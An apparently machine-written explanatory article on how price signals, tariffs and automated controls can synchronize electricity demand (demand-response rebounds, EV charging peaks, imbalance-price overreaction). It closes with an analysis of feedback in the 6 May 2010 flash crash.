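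Another remedy is for users to reveal their flexibility before the market sets the price. European power exchanges already let a utility do this by submitting several complete daily profiles, for example one with a peak in the evening and another with the same peak at night. The market accepts exactly one. When the simulated utilities did this, costs stayed low however many users were flexible. The utility must then make its customers' devices follow the chosen profile, which Kühnlenz and colleagues assume it can do. Some feedback remains, because bids also depend on how much energy users have stored or postponed. Heaters and air conditioners that bid can still oscillate.

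### Ramp limits and weak responses

Ramp limits restrict how quickly a power plant can change its output or a user can change their consumption. Limits on users calm the market because they weaken the response to each price. Limits on generators make swings more dangerous because, as Roozbehani told MIT News, generators will have a hard time keeping up if demand oscillates wildly. Economic work by Cho and Meyn, which Roozbehani and colleagues discuss, found volatile prices even in a market where the operator knew everything about users and matched supply and demand without delay. Prices were volatile only because generators could not change their output fast enough.

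Fast-responding users also have little reason to stabilize prices. If a device can adjust instantly, its owner loses nothing by responding to every price swing. Battery owners who buy at low prices and sell at high ones earn more when prices vary more.

Even households that respond weakly to price can destabilize demand, because stability depends on how strongly demand responds relative to supply. If a 1% rise in price cuts household demand by only 0.1%, and supply is as elastic as in the linear example, the gain is about 0.08. But when almost every power plant is already running, a 1% rise in price may bring as little as 0.05% more supply, and the same household response gives a gain of 2.

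Automation could also change how demand responds to prices. Kühnlenz and colleagues expect automated devices to provide almost all the flexibility in demand. They think people will make few changes by hand, since even adjusting the heating saves at most a few euros a day. A dishwasher set to run in the cheapest hour will do so whether that hour is cheaper by one cent or by twenty, and many identical dishwashers may start in the same second. How people respond when they check prices themselves is therefore a poor guide to how their devices will respond.

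Britain's Economy 7 tariff already offers seven cheap hours at night, mainly for storage heaters, and hourly tariffs based on day-ahead prices are common in the Nordic countries. But the case that household tariffs could destabilize a grid still rests on models. Kühnlenz and colleagues assumed rather than measured how their users respond, and Roozbehani and colleagues wrote that their results needed more experimental studies and actual market data. The field evidence of swings comes from firms that respond much faster than households do.

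### Firms that follow the imbalance price

The Belgian and Dutch firms that help balance the grid by deviating from their schedules are responding to the imbalance price, which a firm pays or receives for its deviation in each quarter-hour. Batteries and other fast equipment respond to the live data that grid operators publish much as they would to a real-time price.

This price can be very sensitive to small changes because of how operators calculate it. According to TenneT's *Electricity market* page, the price in the Netherlands depends on the most expensive balancing bid that the operator activates, so one costly bid can set the price for the whole quarter-hour. Belgium uses a neutral price while the national imbalance is below 25 megawatts in either direction, because the operator does not want firms to respond to such small deviations. Just beyond that threshold the price can jump,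 which corresponds to a very large b in the linear example.

Bruninx and colleagues compared Belgium's current formula with two alternatives proposed by the grid operator, Elia. One smooths the jump, and the other takes a volume-weighted average of the bids, so that a small purchase from an expensive bid has less effect. When only a few batteries followed the price, the current and smoothed formulas led to lower costs than the averaging formula, because their stronger signal drew a larger response that the grid could still use. At 300 megawatts of batteries and above, the averaging formula led to the lowest costs, because its less extreme prices caused fewer overshoots. Under all three formulas, costs first fell and then rose as more batteries followed the price.

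In the simulation, the batteries' profits only weakly discourage herding. Profit per megawatt fell steeply as the first 200 megawatts joined and more slowly after that. Cautious batteries, which acted only at more extreme prices, earned more than moderately cautious ones once the total reached 100 megawatts, possibly because they were caught in fewer overshoots. Owners might therefore learn to be more cautious, but the simulated batteries do not learn, and their price thresholds come from 2022 data. The simulation also leaves out balancing power from neighbouring countries.

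Learning may not be enough to prevent overreaction. Eugene Litvinov of ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, told MIT News that users would respond to one another as well as to prices, "like a game". When Lips and Lens let the two firms in their model learn from repeated rounds, a significant fraction of the games still ended in an overreaction. Elia's *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025) includes a plan to test the proposed formulas on self-learning bots, which could show how firms adapt to a formula before real money is at stake.

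TenneT's longer publication delay tested the effect of delay on a live grid. One sign of overshoot is a quarter-hour in which TenneT has to activate reserves in both directions because the balance swings between surplus and shortage. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Dutch price combines two systems. Normally, surpluses and shortages have the same price. After a quarter-hour with such reversals, TenneT can charge a separate price for each, which makes it riskier to guess which way the balance will go.

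Spectral, an energy technology company, reported that quarter-hours of this kind had become 50% more frequent despite the longer delay. They were as common with a five-minute delay as with a two-minute one. TenneT has since reversed the change and begun adjusting the software that calls on its reserves. The effect of the delay is hard to isolate because many new firms with small installations entered the market over the same years, and TenneT joined PICASSO, a European platform for sharing balancing power, which changed the price. The effects of older data and a weaker response may have cancelled out, or the delay may have mattered less than the other changes.

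Grid operators still want firms to respond to prices. On sunny weekend afternoons, when solar output is high and consumption is low, Belgium can run short of ways to use or export the surplus. Elia is counting on firms that react to prices, as well as on its own reserves, to deal with this (*Summer Outlook 2026*). Eurelectric (2026), the European electricity industry association, wants operators to publish better information on the state of the system, closer to real time, so that more firms can respond.

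Sweden is now considering the same step. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, reviewed the experience of Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands for a Swedish energy research body. They found that firms respond to imbalance prices even where the rules forbid it, because the price gives them an incentive to. Withholding live data would therefore not stop the practice, but could limit it to large firms that can forecast the price themselves. Tolstrup et al. also note that these responses can come from cheap equipment that cannot join the formal reserve markets, which can lower the total cost of balancing.

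The same study warns of overreaction and problems at network bottlenecks. Batteries that together restore the national balance could still overload nearby lines.

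## New demand peaks after demand response

A grid operator can also reduce demand directly, by sending devices a request to switch off for a while or by switching them off remotely. This is called demand response, as is changing electricity use in response to prices. Most demand response postpones consumption, because a cold house still needs heating and an empty car battery still needs charging. When many devices catch up at the same time, they create a rebound peak, which can be higher than the peak the operator was trying to avoid.

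### How an interruption synchronizes thermostats

Thermostatic loads, such as air conditioners, heat pumps and water heaters, switch on and off to keep a temperature within a band. An air conditioner might cool a room to 19.5°C, switch off, and start again once the room has warmed to 20.5°C. If the temperature falls at speed v while the machine runs and rises at speed w while it is off, the machine runs for a fraction w/(v + w) of the time. *Decentralized demand response for temperature-constrained appliances* (2017) applies this to a large population. When thousands of appliances are at unrelated points in their cycles, some start as others stop, and the same fraction of them is running at any moment. Total demand is therefore nearly constant, even though each appliance is either at full power or off.

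Sinitsyn, Kundu and Backhaus (2012), in *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations*, simulated an operator interrupting these cycles. The 10,000 simulated air conditioners ran about 40% of the time, in cycles of roughly 45 minutes, and together drew 60 megawatts. The operator switched them all off for ten minutes and then let them return to normal. Demand fell to zero during the interruption and then rose to more than 100 megawatts.

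A rough calculation with identical machines, each running for 18 minutes and pausing for 27, explains the extra demand. After the ten-minute interruption, the 40% that had been running resume, and another 22% start because they were due to start during the interruption. No machine stops for almost seven minutes, because even the coolest rooms have warmed through more than a third of the temperature band. During that time other rooms reach the upper limit, and their machines add another 15%. By then 77% of the machines are running, drawing about 115 megawatts.

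Machines that start together finish together, and few other rooms are then warm enough for their machines to start. In the same calculation, demand falls below 5 megawatts about 34 minutes after the interruption ends and then climbs again. If the machines were identical, the swings would never stop. In the simulation, the machines' cooling power and the rooms' thermal properties varied by about 7%, and temperatures fluctuated at random, so the cycles gradually drifted apart, but such swings can still last for several cycles.

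A small change in thermostat settings has a similar effect. When Sinitsyn and colleagues raised every thermostat by 0.4°C, which residents would hardly notice, the air conditioners in the coolest rooms switched off immediately and total demand then swung widely. The change was meant to reduce demand modestly, but it also disturbed the even spread of temperatures that had kept demand steady.

After a request, the appliances' cycles take time to spread out again. The 2017 appliance paper assumes that requests are rare enough, compared with the length of a cycle, for small irregularities to scatter the cycles before the next request. An operator that interrupted the same devices every hour could not rely on that assumption.

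Longer interruptions can cause a rebound as large as the original reduction. Conte, Massucco and colleagues (2023), in *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters*, simulated a controller that lowered the temperature settings of 600 heaters by almost 3°C between 2 and 4 p.m. When the controller restored the settings immediately afterwards, demand rose above its normal level by about as much as it had fallen, and stayed high for about an hour. The rebound disappeared when the controller spent another two hours adjusting the settings to hold total demand at its normal level, then gradually gave up control over a further hour. It sent every heater the same adjustment throughout, but measured their total demand every minute and corrected the signal accordingly.

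### A heat-pump trial on Bornholm

Müller and Jansen (2018), in *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems*, measured rebounds in inhabited homes on the Danish island of Bornholm. The trial covered 322 buildings with heat pumps of different makes and ages. A remote signal could stop a pump from running but not start one, and the pump's own thermostat took over again when the signal ended. The researchers ran more than 70 experiments, with up to 209 pumps at a time, and used the remaining homes as a comparison group.

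In a typical experiment, researchers stopped the heat pumps in 141 homes between 10 and 11 p.m., when the outdoor temperature was close to freezing. Demand averaged 159 kilowatts below the level expected from the comparison group's use. Once the pumps could run again, demand peaked at 128 kilowatts above the expected level.

Researchers interrupted the pumps in the same 74 homes twice, for an hour each time, to test whether a staggered release would reduce the rebound. The rebound reached 64.8 kilowatts when all the pumps became free to run at noon, but stayed below 32.6 kilowatts when they spread the release over 45 minutes. They based each pump's release time on how long its house could go without heating, which they had estimated from electricity use and outdoor temperature. These estimates varied enough between homes to spread the release times well. The researchers tried each method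 only once, so other differences between the two occasions may explain part of the improvement. Staggering also makes some homes wait up to 45 minutes longer for heat.

Müller and Jansen give a formula for the expected rebound of a single home:

rebound = (T/t) × (1 − d) × P

T is the length of the interruption, t is the time the house takes to cool from the top of its temperature band to the bottom, d is the fraction of time the pump normally runs, and P is its power. The formula applies when T is no longer than t. The first factor is the probability that the house has reached the bottom of its band by the end of the interruption, so the pump starts immediately. The second factor allows for the chance that the pump would have been running anyway. With a one-hour interruption, a house that cools in two hours and a 3-kilowatt pump that runs 40% of the time, the expected rebound is 0.9 kilowatts.

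In severe cold the heat pumps run almost constantly. Interrupting them saves a lot of power but causes little rebound, because few more pumps can start afterwards than were already running. The rebound is also small in warm weather, because the houses cool slowly and few pumps need to restart. The researchers calculated that the largest rebounds, of 230 to 247 kilowatts for 209 homes, would follow interruptions of more than an hour at outdoor temperatures between 11 and 16°C.

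Their median prediction error was 6.7% for the average reduction and 22.9% for the peak of the rebound. To predict the reduction, an operator needs to know how many pumps are likely to be running. The rebound also depends on how close together they restart, which is harder to estimate.

### Why bidding did not keep devices apart

One way to try to stagger devices is a local market that lets the warmest rooms cool first. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulated such a market with 1,000 air conditioners that bid for electricity every five minutes. Each bid between $10 and $50 per megawatt-hour, bidding more the warmer its room was compared with its setting. A coordinator then announced a price, and any air conditioner that had bid at least that much could run. The coordinator normally passed on a base price from the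 wider grid. If demand at that price would exceed the capacity of the local line, it raised the price until demand fitted.

The base price was $42 for six hours, $20 for the next six, and then $9. At $42 most bids were too low, so the rooms warmed up, and within a few hours their temperatures had become similar. When the price fell to $20, the machines' combined demand reached the line's limit. The coordinator raised the price, and demand stayed flat while the rooms settled close to their set temperatures. At $9 demand began to swing widely and repeatedly reached the limit.

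The bids failed to prevent this because they depended on temperature, and the market made the temperatures more alike. Ordinary thermostats leave rooms spread across the temperature band. An auction that always cools the warmest rooms first removes these differences, so the bids converge too. A small change in price can then switch a large group of machines on or off. A price of $9 was also below almost every bid, so it held back hardly any machines. Their thermostats could cycle as usual, but the rooms were at similar temperatures, as they would be after an interruption.

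Giving the rooms different settings did not help, because a room set to 20°C and one set to 23°C can both be half a degree too warm, and their air conditioners then submit similar bids. More varied rules for turning temperatures into bids would keep the bids further apart. However, Nazir and Hiskens found that having several groups was enough to cause swings if bids were similar within each group, even if the groups differed from one another.

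In another simulation, the limit on the line caused further oscillations. The base price alternated between $14 and $24, and each time it fell, all the machines were ready to start. The coordinator raised the price to protect the line, so only the highest bidders could run. As their rooms cooled, their bids fell and they dropped out. By then a second group's rooms had warmed enough for its bids to succeed. Demand stayed within the limit but oscillated rapidly as the groups alternated.

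The base price followed a fixed schedule, so these swings arose without the unstable cycle of prices and demand that Roozbehani and colleagues analysed. Each bid also covered only the next five minutes, so a machine could not offer to wait half an hour in return for a lower price. The whole-day bids that Kühnlenz and colleagues simulated avoid this weakness.

### Chargers that start when electricity becomes cheap

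A tariff can synchronize devices without any interruption. Time-of-use tariffs charge less during fixed off-peak hours, often at night. Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026) describes them as the most common form of "passive" managed charging in the United States. Drivers generally respond to them by setting a charging schedule. With "active" managed charging, software controls when each car charges and normally ensures it is ready when the driver needs it.

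The simplest schedule starts charging as soon as the cheap period begins. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of price-responsive charging and found that almost all reported a new local peak. In one study, Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 electric cars in South Australia. The cars' demand peaked at 871 kilowatts when drivers paid a flat rate and plugged in on arrival, and at 3,688 kilowatts when timers started charging at the beginning of the off-peak period, around 1 a.m.

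Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested both forms of managed charging in a field experiment in Alberta, Canada. They monitored 202 electric cars from April 2023 and randomly assigned them to three groups in July. Drivers in the time-of-use group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Drivers in the managed group earned the same rate for charging at home at any time, but an app could change when their cars charged. The control group stayed on a flat rate.

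Electric cars were too rare in Alberta for many to share a real transformer, the device that supplies a small group of homes from the local network, so the researchers created "virtual transformers", each serving ten cars from the same group. Every day they gave each virtual transformer a random capacity between 12 and 24 kilowatts and subtracted the typical use of ten households, which left room for one to three cars to charge at once. The app used these limits to schedule the managed cars.

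The table gives the estimated effects. Overload is the amount by which demand exceeded a transformer's capacity. The first two rows compare overload with the same group's average before July, after adjusting for changes in the control group.

| | Time-of-use group | Managed group |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours | −70% | −66% |
| Overload in off-peak hours | +133% | −20% (not statistically significant) |
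| Average maximum demand, compared with the control group | +24% | −17% |

The time-of-use reward worked as intended, and off-peak charging rose by 54%. But many cars now started charging just after 10 p.m., and the overload at that time was larger than the evening overload before the experiment. Peak and off-peak hours each made up half the day, so the estimates imply that total overload rose by only about a tenth. The increase in maximum demand matters more to a network company, because a transformer has to be large enough for the busiest hours.

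Virtual transformers may not represent real neighbourhoods well, since neighbours often have similar routines. When Bailey and colleagues regrouped similar drivers from the time-of-use and control groups, overloads became more frequent in both groups, but the effect of the time-of-use reward was about the same. Overloads also do not usually cause power cuts, because transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods, although frequent overloading shortens their lives.

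Managed charging may be harder for drivers to accept. Twenty of the 70 managed cars left the experiment, compared with nine of the 70 in the time-of-use group. Nine of those 20 dropped out after password errors, probably because the app had trouble connecting to Tesla's system. Drivers who stayed overrode the app in only 44 of 5,743 charging sessions. Even if the cars that left had charged like those in the control group, managed charging would have cut peak-hour overload by more than half.

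Other field studies in Hirth's reviews found similar peaks. Van Montfoort and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 600 Dutch households, in which one group paid an extra network charge for using more than 5 kilowatts between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. This group moved its charging to after 2 a.m., and in groups of ten homes the new overloads outweighed the evening relief. In Flanders, Becker and colleagues used smart-meter data to model local lines. Lines with many high-power car chargers had their winter peak between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m., which the researchers attributed to the night tariff.

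Home batteries can respond in the same way. Hirth cites Lopez Garcia and colleagues' 2026 study of 708 battery installations in low-income British households. Electricity was cheapest for them from 2 to 5 a.m. After the batteries were installed, the households' purchases from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the evening peak before installation.

The size of the peak also depends on how many cars charge on the same night. Unterluggauer and colleagues simulated the Danish municipality of Frederiksberg with all cars electric. If each car charged only when it needed to, starting home charging at midnight raised the area's peak by less than 32%, about as much as uncontrolled charging did. If every car charged daily, or all of them charged on the same day, the peak rose by 183% to 215%.

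Prices can also draw cars to the same night. Brockmann and colleagues simulated Norwegian drivers who plug in on the cheapest nights. In a group of 100 cars with a flat price, charging peaked at 20% of the level it would reach if every car charged at once. The peak rose to 31% when chargers chose the cheapest hours but drivers ignored prices in deciding when to plug in, and to 54% when drivers were as sensitive to price as the model allowed.

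### Prices that respond to charging

Bailey and colleagues expect hourly prices to make local peaks worse than time-of-use tariffs do, because fewer hours are cheap. Hirth reaches a more reassuring conclusion. He simulates 100 German households, half of which have an electric car that follows hourly prices, charges at 11 kilowatts and can feed power back to the grid. The neighbourhood's peak rises by 260% more than its electricity consumption if prices don't respond to charging, but by 5% more if national prices do respond. In the second case, the peak rises by about a quarter before adjusting for higher consumption.

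As with home batteries, Hirth assumes that retailers correctly anticipate their customers' charging. He notes that anecdotal evidence suggests they do not do this in practice, and that if they did, field studies would already reflect the effect of charging on prices. Most countries also have too few electric cars to test the result at the scale he simulates.

The same feedback cannot spread charging within the cheap period of a time-of-use tariff. A retailer may pay more for electricity at midnight if thousands of cars start then, but its customers pay the same at midnight as at 3 a.m. and have no reason to wait. A random starting delay of a few minutes, which Britain requires of home chargers, makes the initial jump in demand less abrupt. It does much less to reduce the overlap between charging sessions, since cars in the Alberta experiment charged for about four hours a day on average.

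### Central control and local limits

Managed charging in Alberta reduced overload because the app took the transformers' limits into account. A central controller that considers only the cost of electricity can create the same peaks as a price signal. Ziras and colleagues used charging data from 2022 and 2023 to simulate a company that minimizes the cost of charging at 200 Danish homes. The company concentrated charging between midnight and 3 a.m., when demand reached about 1,100 kilowatts, compared with a historical peak of about 250 kilowatts for 200 households.

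Samende and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated two larger networks, one semi-urban and one urban, using data from 96 British households. A company managed these households' electric car charging under a time-of-use tariff. In the simulations, a new peak formed at around 1 a.m. once about 20% of households had an electric car. Above 30%, the new peak exceeded the evening peak, and at the highest shares it was up to 2.4 times as high in the semi-urban network and four times as high in the urban one.

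In a field experiment by Brinkel and colleagues in the Dutch city of Utrecht, the operator of public charging stations scheduled car charging using day-ahead electricity prices and an extra network charge that depended on how heavily loaded the local transformer was. Limits on charging at the lower rates prevented a new peak from forming later. Transformers were congested 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% when cars charged without control. The improvement is small, but the day-ahead prices did not create the new local peak that most simulations would predict.

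Direct control also avoids the switching back and forth between similarly cheap hours that announced prices can cause. Hirth points out that a retailer whose contracts let it control the cars can divide them between those hours itself. That solves the retailer's problem in the national market, but it would still need information about local lines to avoid overloading them.

### Thermostats with the same default schedule

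A manufacturer's default setting can synchronize devices even if electricity costs the same all day. Smart thermostats, which about 40% of US homes had in 2021, can let a house cool overnight and warm it again before the residents get up. In a 2022 paper, Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University examined winter data from more than 2,200 homes in New York state. Zhang gives the example of a 6 a.m. default in Space War's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids*. This default is convenient for each household, but if they all keep it, their heating demand rises at the same time.

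Heating up cold houses also makes heat pumps run at the same time. During the night, pumps that hold a steady temperature switch on and off at different times. In the morning, each has to raise the temperature by several degrees, so it may run without a break for an hour or more. Starting the pumps a few minutes apart would therefore do little to lower the peak.

According to Utility Dive, Lee and Zhang's paper found that thermostat control algorithms "can severely increase the winter peak heating demand through load synchronization". It described this as a growing risk for the electricity grid as homes switch to heat pumps, but not yet a big problem. The thermostat data come from real homes, but the effect on a grid with mostly electric heating is a projection. Zhang's main remedy was to make houses much more energy-efficient so that they need less heat.

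### Local peaks and national peaks

The thermostat peak is a concern for the whole electricity system because it comes early on winter mornings. S&P Global (2022) explains that renewable energy is scarce then, so grid operators have to call on fossil-fuel power stations. Car charging at midnight often helps the system, because it moves demand from the evening, when power stations are busiest, to a time when they have spare capacity.

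Suppose ten homes share a 25-kilowatt transformer. Without car charging, they use 14 kilowatts in total at 7 p.m. and 6 kilowatts at midnight. Four of the homes have cars that charge at 7 kilowatts each. On a flat tariff the cars start at different times, and usually only one is charging at 7 p.m., so demand is then 21 kilowatts. If a cheap rate begins at midnight, all four cars start charging then. Demand at 7 p.m. falls to 14 kilowatts, which helps the national grid, but demand at midnight rises to 34 kilowatts. The transformer was adequate under the flat tariff but is now too small, because its capacity is much the same at midnight as in the evening.

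National statistics can hide this problem because early buyers of electric cars tend to live near one another, as Bailey and colleagues note. Some transformers therefore serve many electric cars while the national share is still low. Clustering also weakens the price feedback that Hirth relies on. The adjusted increase in the local peak is 5% if the cars are spread over all of Germany's neighbourhoods, 42% if they are spread over half, and 78% if they are concentrated in a quarter.

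## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss over the next 15 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped about 1,000 points, and no news could explain it. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that anyone comparing only the day's opening and closing prices would not know the crash had happened.

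Prices on an electronic exchange can change with every trade, rather than every few minutes as in electricity markets, so programs can respond to one another many times before a person has time to intervene.

The fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $56,000 at 2:30 that afternoon. The E-mini trades only on CME's electronic exchange in Chicago. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades on stock exchanges. Their prices normally move together because arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

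### The afternoon minute by minute

The standard account of the crash is a September 2010 joint report by staff of the US futures regulator, the CFTC, and the US shares regulator, the SEC. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 article by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings and examines the trading records behind them.

Prices had been falling all day, and buy offers were becoming scarcer. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company, which Aldrich and colleagues name as Waddell & Reed, owned shares and wanted protection against a further fall. Only two one-day sales in the previous 12 months had been as large, and the same company had made one of them. That time, it had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it had needed more than five hours to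 sell the first 75,000 contracts.

This time the company used a single program, which was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

At first the market absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a contract for only seconds, bought some contracts, and longer-term investors bought others. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and sold SPY or the individual shares, which passed the selling on to the stock market. The steep part of the fall began at about 2:42, and the E-mini lost nearly 5% over the next three and a half minutes.

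The table gives E-mini prices from Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), an earlier version of the same article, converted to Eastern time.

| Time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The sell program starts |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
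| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back to its level at 2:32 |

When the pause began, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Over the previous three days, that many contracts had traded every 11 seconds on average. Between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon, trading was ten times as heavy as usual, according to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*.

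CME's system stops trading for five seconds when the next trade would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause on 6 May, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices wavered for about five seconds, then began to climb rapidly.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. These extreme prices came from stub quotes, placeholder offers that dealers post at prices where they never expect to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

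Many of the sell orders were small investors' stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale pushes the price towards the next investor's threshold, so these orders work like the German power plants that would have shut down at 49.5 hertz. By 3:08 most shares were back at realistic prices. Regulators later introduced new rules for halting trade in individual shares.

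### A sell rule that follows volume

Under the 9% rule, the program could still overwhelm the market, because trading volume includes trades that the program's own sales set off. Suppose the program sells a contract to a high-frequency trader, who sells it to another trader a second later, who sells it to a third. The volume is three contracts, although only one has entered the market and still needs a lasting owner.

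A stylized example shows how this can speed up the selling. Other business makes up B contracts a minute, and the program sells s(t) contracts in minute t. Each of these leads to k further contracts traded in the same minute. The program's sales in the next minute are then

s(t + 1) = 0.09 × [B + (1 + k) × s(t)]

Each extra contract sold in one minute leads to 0.09(1 + k) extra contracts sold in the next. The factor 0.09(1 + k) is the loop gain. The rate of selling settles only if the gain is below one, so k must be below about 10.1.

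When B is 10,000 and k is 1, the gain is 0.18 and the program settles at about 1,100 contracts a minute. It settles at about 1,960 when k is 5 and at 9,000 when k is 9. When k is 12, the gain is 1.17 and the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute, followed by about 1,950, 3,190 and 4,630 in the next three. Its selling keeps accelerating until it has nothing left to sell.

These numbers illustrate the rule and are not an estimate for 6 May. In a real market, k would change from minute to minute, and much of the volume would be unrelated to the program.

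Here, more volume always leads to more selling, so the program keeps speeding up, whereas in the electricity example a price that was too high led to one that was too low. The equation also contains no price, so the program doesn't slow down when the price collapses. A rule to stop selling below a certain price would have broken the loop.

In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, slides from a 2014 talk, Kyle argues that this kind of feedback did occur. He says that rapid trading between intermediaries raised the volume, which made the program sell faster, and that the faster selling probably pushed the price down further.

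The program's pace is consistent with a response to volume. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 and a half minutes before the pause, or 2,600 a minute. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the firm the regulators singled out had finished selling by 2:51. The program must therefore have sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about five and a half minutes, at more than 7,000 a minute. Prices were rising by then, so it sold nearly three times as fast during the recovery as during the fall. Its selling speed therefore cannot explain the crash unless the number of willing buyers also changed.

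### What high-frequency traders did

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the volatility on 6 May.

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data for testing this. Some had worked at the CFTC, and they used its audit trail, which identifies the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade. The data cover 3 to 6 May and more than 15,000 accounts. They first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. To qualify, an account's end-of-day holdings had to average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its holdings during the day had to stay even closer to their final level.

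The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries "high-frequency traders" and the rest, about 190 on an average day, "market makers". They based both groups on trading before 6 May so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the classification. They also labelled some traders "fundamental" buyers and sellers, whose net change in position over the day was at least 15% of the volume they traded. Most of the other active accounts were "opportunistic" traders, including many arbitrageurs.

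High-frequency traders accounted for 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash. Yet over the four days including the crash, they never together held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The intermediaries could absorb only a small part of this. Opportunistic traders bought most of the rest, probably while selling shares or SPY.

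Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second. The statistical relationship between high-frequency traders' trades and recent price changes was much the same during the fall as on the previous days, but the relationship for market makers changed. This fits a theory in which market makers can bear only limited risk and withdraw, or demand a much lower price, when selling exceeds their capacity.

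An unchanged strategy can do more damage when the market around it changes. The high-frequency traders bought in the first minutes, which slowed the fall. As their holdings approached their usual limits, shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts by accepting whatever buy offers were available. They were now competing with the sell program for the few remaining buyers. The market could easily have absorbed their sale on an ordinary day, but it was almost twice the size of all the buy offers in the book when the pause began.

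The usual timing of high-frequency traders may also have worsened the fall. On the three previous days, they made 34% of the sales that accepted a standing buy offer. Their share was 55% among the last 100 contracts traded before the best buy price dropped, and 15% just after the drop. So they often took the last buy offers at a price before it dropped. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

The 2010 version adds that high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, like a "hot potato", until falling prices attracted longer-term buyers. The high-frequency traders traded more than 1.4 million contracts that day but rarely held more than 3,000. Traders who saw only the volume could have wrongly concluded that the market had plenty of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

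The records contain trades but not cancelled orders, so a high-frequency trader that withdrew most of its buy offers and kept trading with the rest might look unchanged. The statistical test also did not detect a change, which does not prove that none occurred. The article and the regulators' report are not independent, because the regulators' staff based part of their account of the E-mini market on the researchers' preliminary analysis.

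### Whether the sale was large enough

CME disputed the emphasis on the sell program. It said the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million and less than 9% of the volume while the seller was active. It also described the orders as a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and said market sentiment had clearly turned before they arrived.

The low share of volume is weak evidence that the sale was harmless. The program aimed for 9% of volume, so its share would have been about the same however much pressure it put on the market. Intermediaries could also trade the same contract many times, which made the sale look smaller. The sale far exceeded what intermediaries were willing to hold, since the 35,000 contracts sold before the pause were about six times the largest combined holdings of the high-frequency traders and market makers.

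Those 35,000 contracts are also close to the 34,000 by which fundamental selling exceeded fundamental buying. Without the program, the two might have roughly balanced, although some buyers appeared only because prices had fallen. But the program was far from the only seller. The 2010 version reports net sales by all fundamental sellers of more than 80,000 contracts during the fall, about 15 times the amount in the same minutes of the previous three days.

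Nanex, a market data firm, raised a different objection. It argued that the program only posted offers to sell and never accepted standing buy offers. A seller who waits for buyers puts less direct pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's trading data, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. The other half were limit orders, which set a minimum price and may wait for a buyer. This undermines the claim that the program never accepted standing buy offers, but it leaves open how much of the fall the program caused.

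Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the sale with other market falls that observers linked to large sales. These include the crash of October 1987, when portfolio insurers sold heavily, and the fall in January 2008, when Société Générale liquidated a rogue trader's futures. Each episode had other possible causes, so the comparison makes it plausible that a large sale triggered the flash crash but does not prove it.

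### Why buyers might have withdrawn

If the program was not large enough to cause the crash by itself, something must have made buyers unusually reluctant. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2010) attributes this to "toxic" order flow. A market maker loses money by buying from someone who knows the price is about to fall. E-mini trading is anonymous, so a market maker cannot tell an informed seller from a fund company that is hedging. Hours of one-sided selling therefore look dangerous in either case, and leaving the market is a sensible response.

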